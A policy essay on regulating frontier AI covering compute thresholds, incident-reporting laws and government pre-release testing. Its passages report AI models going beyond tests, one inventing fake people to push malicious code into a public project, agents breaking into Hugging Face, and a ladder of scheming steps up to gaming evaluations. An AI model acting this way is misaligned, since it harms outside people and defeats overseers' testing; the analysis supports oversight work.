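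The statement says only "most", and in a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov argued that it is consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guessed that the models below that threshold were some of the smaller Opus ones. If he is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But those Opus models would not count as frontier models, so the duties attached to each new frontier model would not apply to them. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover any of them that used more than 10^25 FLOP.

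The European threshold has the same problem a little later, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, and assumed that the score rises with the logarithm of training compute:

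capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the developer's methods are. Comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, each generation built to one recipe, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives e^1.77, or roughly 6, so each year developers need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability.

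Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to reproduce that ability later, at this rate and at the threefold rate that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes from earlier work.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute after one year | Compute after two years | Time until it falls below 10^25 FLOP |
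|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | About 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |

At the sixfold rate, developers could almost immediately train a model with this ability that falls outside California's definition, and in little more than a year they could train one that falls outside the EU's presumption.

These numbers are much less certain than they look. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a fiftyfold gain each year, mostly because the three Llama generations imply very different values of k. They also had to assume that better methods help equally at every scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a developer with little compute may not get the full benefit. I would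 not use these estimates to set a legal threshold, but even the slower rate would make a fixed threshold outdated within a few years.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The research group Epoch AI concluded that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it limits how many models are covered, but efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, because they allow developers to train equally capable models with less compute.

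Whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on how long an ability stays dangerous. If defenders repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, the same ability matters less two years later, and regulators can safely raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow. If the danger lasts, as it may with biological weapons, they need to keep monitoring the ability as it spreads to smaller training runs. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run so far. It would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 models a year, but a regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely disclose.

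Another option is to measure how well training worked. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A legal limit on loss would also encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

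### How the triggers compare

| | Training compute | Company size | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it misses | Efficient models below the line | Dangerous models from small developers | Models with dangers the tests do not cover |
| Needless coverage | Large models with no dangerous ability | Harmless models from large companies | Little, if the tests are good |
| Ways to evade it | Train more efficiently, or learn from a larger model's outputs | Split the company or shift its accounts | Hide abilities, or decline to take part |
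| Can a developer know in advance? | Yes, from its training plan | Mostly, from its accounts | Not reliably |

A company can fall below a compute threshold without meaning to evade the law, because training with less compute saves money whether or not a threshold exists. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a large one, raises the harder question of whether to count the large model's compute, since most of the compute behind the small model's abilities went into the large one. A capability test avoids that question because it doesn't depend on how much compute was used.

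Developers most need to know in advance whether they are covered when a duty begins early. A government that wants notice of a training run cannot use a test of the finished model to decide who must give it. Finding out late matters less when the duty is to let officials examine a model shortly before release, though a developer that learns only a week before launch that it is covered may have to postpone. This favours using company size or compute to decide who must keep the government informed, and measured capability to decide which models need closer examination.

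Someone also has to keep the thresholds current. An early version of SB 53 let California's attorney general adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power. The state's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, so updating a threshold requires a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it implements the law.

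### Open-weight, fine-tuned and foreign models

A compute threshold applies equally to open and closed models, and the EU withdraws most of its exemptions for open models once they count as posing systemic risk. Efficient open models can still fall below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its open-weight V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. A company trigger covers open models only if a large enough firm publishes them. The capability test in the American order could apply to any model, but the administration has left open-weight models out of the programme.

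Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can add a dangerous ability or remove safeguards at very little cost. SB 53 counts the compute of the original training run together with any later modification. Read literally, this rule could make a small firm a frontier developer for adjusting a very large model it had downloaded, although the revenue test would spare it the heaviest duties. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning, according to a California Assembly analysis. European Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute. Low-cost fine-tuning that removes safeguards uses far less compute than either threshold. A capability test could identify the modified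 model, but only if someone submits it or officials look for it.

Foreign developers are hard to reach by any of these routes. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and SB 53 does not limit its definition of a developer to American firms. But enforcement is easier against a company with offices or paying customers in the jurisdiction than against one that only posts weights online. Executive Order 14409 depends on developers coming forward, which a Chinese company has little reason to do. American officials can still test Chinese open-weight models after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

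## What developers must report, and when

A reporting rule must specify six things for developers that meet its threshold: the event that triggers a report, what the report must contain, when it is due, who receives it, who else may see it, and the penalty for a missing or false report. For visibility before release, the trigger matters most, because a report triggered by the release comes too late even if it is due within a day.

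### The European notice and model report

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to report unusually early. They must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a model meets the legal test for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Planned training compute can be enough to show that a model will meet the test, so the two-week period can begin before training starts.

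Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, a paper from the safety group Apollo Research, argue that even this is too late, because a developer could discover a dangerous ability and wait two weeks to report it. The criticism is fair when the discovery of an ability triggers the reporting deadline, but weaker when planned compute triggers it, because the developer then gives notice months before anyone could use the model.

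Developers give more detail if they sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document for showing how they comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. It describes the model, the risks they found, their safeguards and their reasons for releasing it. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and already has an interim version, so officials may read most of it about three weeks after the public gets the model.

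The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act itself still requires a company that has not signed to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The maximum fine for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

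### The American rule that lapsed

The United States came close to requiring similar early notice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence. The order instructed the Commerce Department to require reports on training the largest models, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the order did not specify what the reports had to contain.

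In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the missing details. Every quarter, a company would tell the bureau about covered training runs under way or planned to start within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, and could ask for clarification. Pistillo and Stix note that these questions could go beyond red-team results. The bureau had not finalized the proposal when President Trump rescinded the order.

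### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report mainly when they release a model, when an incident occurs, and every three months. It does not require notice when training starts.

A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it releases the model. Companies used to choose their own timing. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August, according to Pistillo and Stix.

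Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot obtain the incident reports or the summaries through the state's public records law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

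California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 would probably not have counted unless it caused an injury or the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration. Registration identifies the companies that build frontier models but doesn't show officials what those companies are training.

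Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

### The bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a federal equivalent. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would require developers to send incident reports to the director of CAISI, and large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Fines would reach $1 million a day.

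Much of the opposition was to a clause that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the clause would turn the current floor for state laws "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

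In July the sponsors made a separate bill out of the part on frontier models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9925, divides developers into three tiers by compute, revenue and spending on AI, with more duties in each higher tier:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially changed model, covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments.
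- Every frontier developer would report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours, and would tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Large developers would register, publish a framework, pay for a yearly audit and send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.
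- Very large developers would also hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to assess them continuously and report at least every six months.

Its definition of an incident is much broader than California's. It covers any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control, even if no one is hurt. But the 72 hours start only when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that monitors its models badly would learn those facts later, and so could report later without missing the deadline.

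The bill also lets a developer postpone the public report when it supplies a model to a few trusted partners under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, but only if the Under Secretary gets the report no later than the partners get the model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as a release and requires no report.

Fines would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the state laws the bill is meant to displace. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, and could sue companies that break the rules.

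Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced on June 25, is much shorter and has an earlier trigger. Developers would report dangerous capabilities, as well as security breaches and safety incidents, to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovering them, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would tell congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs about the most serious cases within 48 hours. After consulting developers and other experts, it would also decide which models to cover and how serious a finding must be to require a report. Depending on those decisions, the bill could produce a valuable early warning or very few reports.

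| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | A model meets, or will meet, the EU's test | Two weeks | European Commission |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Abandoned | Training under way or planned within six months | Quarterly | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| California SB 53 | In force | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
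| California SB 53 | In force | Assessment of risk from internal use | Usually every three months | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State financial regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Dangerous capability, breach or incident | Seven days | Secretary of Commerce |

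Neither bill had reached the House floor by September 17, nor had any other AI bill (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), and Moran's bill is listed before the same committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 9477 (119th)*). In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September and, after the Hugging Face incident, hoped to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

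Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

### Who should receive what

Most of these rules send a report to one agency or publish it for everyone. Kolt and colleagues designed something in between, with recipients that depend on the kind of information:

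| Information | Examples | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training data and methods, planned training runs, data-centre locations, usage trends | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Test results, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous abilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, security standards, customer screening, cases where procedures failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

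If a developer found that criminals had used its model to write malware, other developers would receive a description of the misuse so that they could look for it on their own systems. They would receive nothing about the model's design or training data. The developer could stay anonymous to its competitors, although they might identify it from a distinctive test. Government would know the developer's name. Within government, evidence of a dangerous ability might go only to the agencies that need it, such as a biosecurity agency for a biological risk.

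Under the scheme, competitors would receive safeguards but not commercially valuable capabilities. Some advances are both, such as a new method of making a model follow instructions. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and give examples from cybersecurity and biosecurity, but they do not draw a precise line.

It is riskier for developers to share signs of dangerous abilities with each other than to share incidents. When they learn that a competitor's model can do something remarkable, they know it is possible and may hurry. Pistillo and Stix worry about this kind of race and would send early warnings only to government safety institutes.

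Kolt and colleagues also leave open when developers should report. They ask whether it should be a fixed number of days before a release or when a model reaches some level of capability or risk, though they think such a level may be harder to define.

### Reporting the early signs of a danger

Pistillo and Stix choose capability, and try to define it by working backwards from the danger. They divide a dangerous ability into "precursory capabilities", simpler skills without which the dangerous one is impossible. For example, robbing a vault requires picking locks, which requires skill with tools, which requires good hand-eye coordination. A developer would test for such skills during development and report each one when it first appeared, well before the model could do the dangerous thing.

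Their worked example is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. The model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it.
2. It can reason that its goals differ from theirs, and about pursuing its own covertly.
3. It can reason that it is less likely to succeed if others discover its goals.
4. It can hide its abilities or pretend to share its developers' goals during tests.
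5. It can do so under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

Pistillo and Stix group the steps into zones. As a model moves towards the last zone, the institute receiving the reports would protect them more strictly and warn foreign counterparts that could keep the information secure.

They chose safety institutes as recipients partly because most of these bodies cannot punish anyone, so companies have less reason to withhold information. Because the EU's AI Office can impose penalties, they suggest either a barrier between its staff who receive reports and those who enforce the law, or leniency like that the EU offers the first company to provide evidence of a cartel.

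Unlike any American law in force, the scheme separates the reporting of a newly discovered ability from the model's release. But it works only if experts agree on the steps for each danger, and a model may pass several steps between two rounds of tests. The early steps for scheming are also so basic that nearly every frontier model might trigger a report, while a model that reaches the later steps may go unreported because it can hide its abilities during tests. The scheme suits hacking better, because testers can check directly whether a model finds a flaw, writes working attack code and breaks into a system.

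### One training run through the year

An imaginary company plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. It has enough revenue to count as a large developer in California and New York, it sells in Europe, and it has signed the Code of Practice. The last column applies if the proposals have become law and cover the model, and if the company notices each event on the day it happens.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Reports under rules in force by then | Reports under proposed or abandoned rules |
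|---|---|---|---|
| February 1 | The company settles the size of the run | EU: notice by February 15 | 2024 Commerce proposal: next quarterly notice |
| March 1 | Training begins | None | None beyond the quarterly notices |
| April 15 | The unfinished model can find software flaws but not exploit them | None | Pistillo and Stix: immediate report to a safety institute |
| June 10 | The model exploits flaws by itself | None | AI Incident Reporting Act: report by June 17 |
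| July 1 | Staff start using the model widely | California: next quarterly summary | FRONTIER Act: next quarterly summary |
| July 20 | During a test, the model breaks into another firm's server; nobody is hurt | EU: by July 25, if the breach is serious enough. New York: by July 23, if it meets the state's definition. California: probably none | FRONTIER Act: by July 23, if this is a loss of control. AI Incident Reporting Act: by July 27 |
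| October 1 | Public release | EU: Model Report, or an interim version and the rest by October 22. California: public report | FRONTIER Act: public report |

The company does not have to tell any government about this model's abilities between the European notice in February and the incident in July, although it has known since June 10 that the model can hack by itself. If it sent California its last quarterly summary on June 30, the next would be due at the end of September, a day before the release. Without the incident, officials might get no compulsory warning that anyone could act on. Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409 could fill part of the gap, but only from about September 1.

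The FRONTIER Act would have improved the handling of the July incident but done little about the lack of reporting before it. Of the two bills, only Moran's would have required a report in June.

### Models that stay inside the company

The gap is larger if the company never releases the model, because a reporting rule triggered by release would never apply to it, however powerful it was. Axios reported on November 24, 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that the two companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones internal. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

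California's quarterly summaries were meant to address this, but the six weeks in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally could fall entirely between two summaries. Developers also have to summarize only "any" risk assessment, so one that had not assessed a model would have little to send. The FRONTIER Act would keep the quarterly interval but require the Under Secretary's agreement to any other schedule. It would also extend the independent assessments of very large developers to cover internal use.

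European law is unclear about models used only inside a company. A recital to the AI Act, which explains the law but isn't binding, exempts models used only for inessential internal processes, but says that models posing systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission would still learn of a coming model from the two-week notice. However, the Model Report is due when the company puts the model on the market, which may never happen.

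A more direct solution would be to require a short notice when staff first get wide access to a model, or when the company first lets it run research or change code with little supervision. This need not add much work, since Anthropic already held a 24-hour review before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview. Deciding which versions count would be difficult, because developers constantly try out unfinished models, and a notice for each would make the important notices hard to find. Companies would reasonably want these notices kept from competitors, so the notices would fit Kolt and colleagues' government-only category.

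### False and empty reports

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a developer from knowingly including an inaccurate statement in its release report or using the report to convey a false impression, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban does not mention incident reports, but lying to a federal agency is already a crime. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report certain dangers. False reports are harder to detect than to punish, and an employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a report left out a test that went badly.

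Auditors can find problems that officials reading a report would miss. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer's yearly auditor would see unredacted records and could interview staff. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. But the developer would still choose and pay the auditor. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own framework, so a company with undemanding rules could pass easily unless the Under Secretary, who must set minimum standards, made them strict.

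The verification organisations for very large developers would have a harder job, because they would judge whether the safeguards are adequate. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. An organisation could lose its licence if it failed to identify inadequate protections in models it verified.

Developers could also use redactions to hide bad news. The bill would let them black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish, but they would have to justify each redaction, keep the redacted information for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Under the clauses on audit reports, however, the Under Secretary would receive a redacted version. If Congress takes up the bill again, it should clarify which rule prevails.

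Empty reports are a harder problem, because a company can write several pages of true statements without giving officials any useful information. Pistillo and Stix found this weakness in nearly every arrangement they examined in 2024. Most did not specify which dangerous capabilities a developer should report, or when. Templates would help somewhat, but the abandoned Commerce proposal had a better remedy. It would have let officials follow up on a vague answer by asking for the missing test result.

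Heavier penalties can also make reports worse. Kolt and colleagues warn that a developer obliged to disclose its test results may test less thoroughly, and that reports can expose it to lawsuits. They suggest protecting companies from liability that arises from reporting, while punishing negligent or deliberate misreporting. That protection should be narrow, so that a company does not escape responsibility for an accident just because it reported the accident on time.

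### The compelled-speech objection

American reporting laws also face a constitutional objection. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech, and requiring a company to describe the dangers of its own product arguably compels speech.

Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California partly support the objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court ruled against parts of a state law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess the risks their services posed to children. Those assessments would have gone to state officials on request and stayed confidential, so sending reports only to the government may not resolve the objection. In both cases the court was concerned that the state was making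 companies give opinions on contested subjects. A developer could make the same argument about having to assess whether its model might contribute to a catastrophe.

Defenders of reporting laws reply that the government has long required companies to disclose facts about their products. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial advertising if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since applied the decision to other commercial disclosures. The compute used in a training run, the theft of model weights and the result of a hacking test are all facts. Defenders can also argue that the 2024 cases are different because they involved state pressure on companies over what their users could say or see, while these reports concern whether a model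 helps someone build a weapon. The distinction is imperfect, because a model's answers may be protected speech.

The reply works well for notices of training runs and incidents, but less well for published risk assessments, which require judgement about what might happen. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to report only events and test results, but officials would then not learn how dangerous a developer thinks its model is.

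## How governments test models before release

Pre-deployment testing lets officials examine an unreleased model directly instead of relying on the developer's report, which covers only what the developer looked for and chose to include. Officials may find dangers the developer missed, but they still depend on the developer for access to the model and enough time to test it.

### One test from start to finish

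UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and described the work in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The evaluation is a good example because the institute published the test design as well as the scores.

Before a test begins, the developer and the testers agree which version of the model the testers will use, for how long, how they will protect it and who may see the results. Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Mythos Preview, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, although no law required it to.

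What testers can learn depends on the access they have. Testers who use a model as customers do, with every safeguard on, mostly learn how well the safeguards work. If the model refuses to attack a computer, they can't tell whether it could have. Developers therefore often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. UK AISI can switch off the filters that normally block hacking requests. CAISI's agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers without sending it to a company's ordinary servers.

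Next the testers choose tasks. UK AISI used two kinds for Mythos Preview. In a "capture the flag" challenge, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. These challenges range in difficulty up to expert level, but each tests a single skill. A "cyber range" is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first looking around to complete takeover. Another, Cooling Tower, involves operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment.

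The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, a process called elicitation. A model that has to stop early looks weaker than it is. UK AISI allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at the easier challenges, 50 million for the harder ones and 100 million for the ranges. It averaged five attempts at each challenge and ten at The Last Ones.

Mythos Preview completed 73% of the expert challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over the simulated company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how skilled it is with industrial equipment.

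UK AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. The range was easier to attack than a real company's network because it had no staff trying to stop the attack and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but would not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

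Testers evaluate safeguards separately, by leaving them on and trying to get around them. In 2025 CAISI did this with ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the agency early access, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the AI. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder impersonate the user on other websites. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed the flaws within one business day.

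Finally, the testers send the developer their findings, and the developer decides what to do. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic already had its own evidence and held the model back from general release. UK AISI's account does not mention any change Anthropic made because of the institute's tests. The institute independently checked the company's claims and compared the model with earlier ones, whose cyber abilities it had tracked since 2023.

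### The agreements behind the tests

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI.

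The agreements cover testing before and after release, and joint research. Specialists from across government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST's announcement does not list the models or the results, so outsiders cannot tell from it how often CAISI found a serious problem or how often a developer fixed one before release.

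A company can withdraw from its agreement at any time, according to The Next Web, and CAISI cannot compel it to hand over a model or documents. Companies have reasons to stay, because cooperation makes them look responsible and may help them avoid stricter laws. This gives CAISI some leverage, but less when the government says it does not want to regulate.

UK AISI has done work on a similar scale. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in chemistry and biology as well as cyber. Some of this research took place after the models were released.

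### The 30-day period and the August framework

Section 3(b) of Executive Order 14409 added a second American route, for covered frontier models only. It provides for government access up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, a date that may be long before the public gets it. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that gave the government a model three days before its partners got it would still be within the terms in the Federal Register.

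If the order had been in force for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced for its partners on April 7, the period could have started on March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. The public could not use a model of the same class until June, so officials would have had about three months' warning. A developer that skipped the partner stage might give them much less, because the order provides no separate period before a public release.

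The order also protects developers by making access to their models subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, use of the model and the risk of leaks by insiders. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies could still come to feel obliged to accept the review period.

The administration finished the framework for this access by the order's deadline in early August. Outsiders know little about it beyond what the order had settled, except that it excludes open-weight models. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. Companies that went to the White House on August 4 agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI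 rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the framework's details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether testers usually get the full 30 days, or what officials do when a model worries them. Developers that have not joined also cannot plan for the tests.

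### What later tests found

In May 2026 UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It took over the company network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten. Shah (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The rise from three network takeovers to six could be luck, because ten attempts are so few. The success on Cooling Tower matters more, because a month earlier officials who relied on the first test might have thought industrial systems were beyond the model.

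The retest added to the evidence that models' cyber abilities were growing faster than UK AISI had forecast, but it did not decide a release, because Anthropic had already restricted Mythos Preview. In November 2025 the institute estimated that these abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The earlier estimate implies almost threefold growth in a year and the later one almost sixfold, so a set of tests that is hard enough in January may be too easy by autumn.

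A third test went wrong in July 2026, when UK AISI compared one of its cyber ranges with a new one, running seven models 122 times in all. It switched off the developers' filters and gave the models internet access, as it usually did to see what they could do at their best. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), models went beyond the task in 10 of the runs and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, a model tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

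Nine of those ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 runs. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the version tested was not on sale and, in some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve without going outside it. But the model sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. Mythos 5 was already with trusted partners, so there was no release to postpone, but UK AISI changed its own methods. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its work only about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

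The new controls include tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of tests. UK AISI needed both, but they may make tests less realistic, since a criminal would give the model full access. Testers will have to choose between slightly underestimating a model's abilities and exposing people outside the test to it, and a public body can hardly choose the second.

### What a test can miss

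Some outside testers told Axios that they now get far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often share one connection to the model with a limit on usage, which seriously hinders thorough testing. For example, ten attempts on a cyber range can use 100 million tokens each, or a billion in total. At a hypothetical limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, the exercise would take about a week. Government testers may get better terms, but they also depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the testing organisation METR, said that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side."

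Even with more time, tests can underestimate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so the published score was lower than what an attacker using more tokens could get. Rare successes are also easy to miss. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 5% of them will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, but an attacker who makes a hundred attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once.

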